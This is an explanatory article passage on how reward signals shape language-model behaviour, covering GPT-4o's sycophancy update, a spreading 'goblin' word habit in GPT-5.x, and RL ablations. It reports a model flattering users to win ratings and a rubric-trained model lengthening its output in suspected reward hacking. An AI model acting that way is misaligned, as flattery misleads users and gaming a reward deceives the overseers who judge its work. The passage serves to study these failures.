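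OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it tests many small changes separately and then combines them. Training uses several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

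OpenAI believes that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't explain what that signal measures or how much weight it lost. A change in weights alone could be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on user ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points, but if the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

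User ratings are fresh judgements of a released model's own answers, much like the data developers need to retrain a reward model. But OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced that preference. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, since an answer that pleases someone immediately may not serve them well over time.

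Before releasing the update, OpenAI got generally good results on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct preferences and usage. These measures partly repeated the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would do well in the trials.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI put more weight on the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

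OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the user-rating signal, so the account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes.

### A habit that spread across versions

The GPT-4o problem appeared in one update, and restoring the previous version removed it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more persistent problem. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

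OpenAI traced many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions. Mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in its answers as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, a reward signal meant to encourage the playful style had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

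OpenAI applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The habit could also spread through the model's answers, because OpenAI reused some of them as examples for supervised training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

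OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

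The evidence for this explanation is fairly good, because OpenAI found the preference in the reward scores and the words in the later training data. But OpenAI didn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without those examples, so we don't know how much of the habit came from reused answers.

Meta reused answers from earlier versions of Llama 2 to restore skills that later versions had lost. Reusing old answers can also pass on unwanted habits. Correcting the reward model would not remove a habit that the next model learns from supervised examples, and a KL penalty could help preserve it if the reference model already has it.

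### Few comparisons with and without a control

Developers rarely publish the runs that would show whether a control worked. Meta reports that it added a likelihood term, masked formatting tokens and averaged models when training Llama 3, but it gives no figures for the separate effect of each. In its accounts, OpenAI gives no reward weights and doesn't mention a KL penalty, a reference model or a length control, so another developer can't tell whether these controls were missing or failed.

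*DAPO* is more informative. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, as the researchers added one change after another.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Loosen the upper limit on updates | 38 |
| Add the length penalty | 41 |
| Weight every token equally in the loss | 42 |
| Skip problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

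The length penalty added three points at that stage, though it might have added more or less if the changes had been made in a different order. No row isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty, so the results show only that training could succeed without it.

A length penalty lowered accuracy in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). The reward came from a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark from 22.8% to 24.6%, but it also made the model's reasoning and answers much longer. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and cut the reward to zero at 16,000. Accuracy fell to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning, and the median reasoning length was 4,012 tokens, about half the length at which the penalty began. The researchers think the shorter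 reasoning may have hurt performance on tasks that need many steps.
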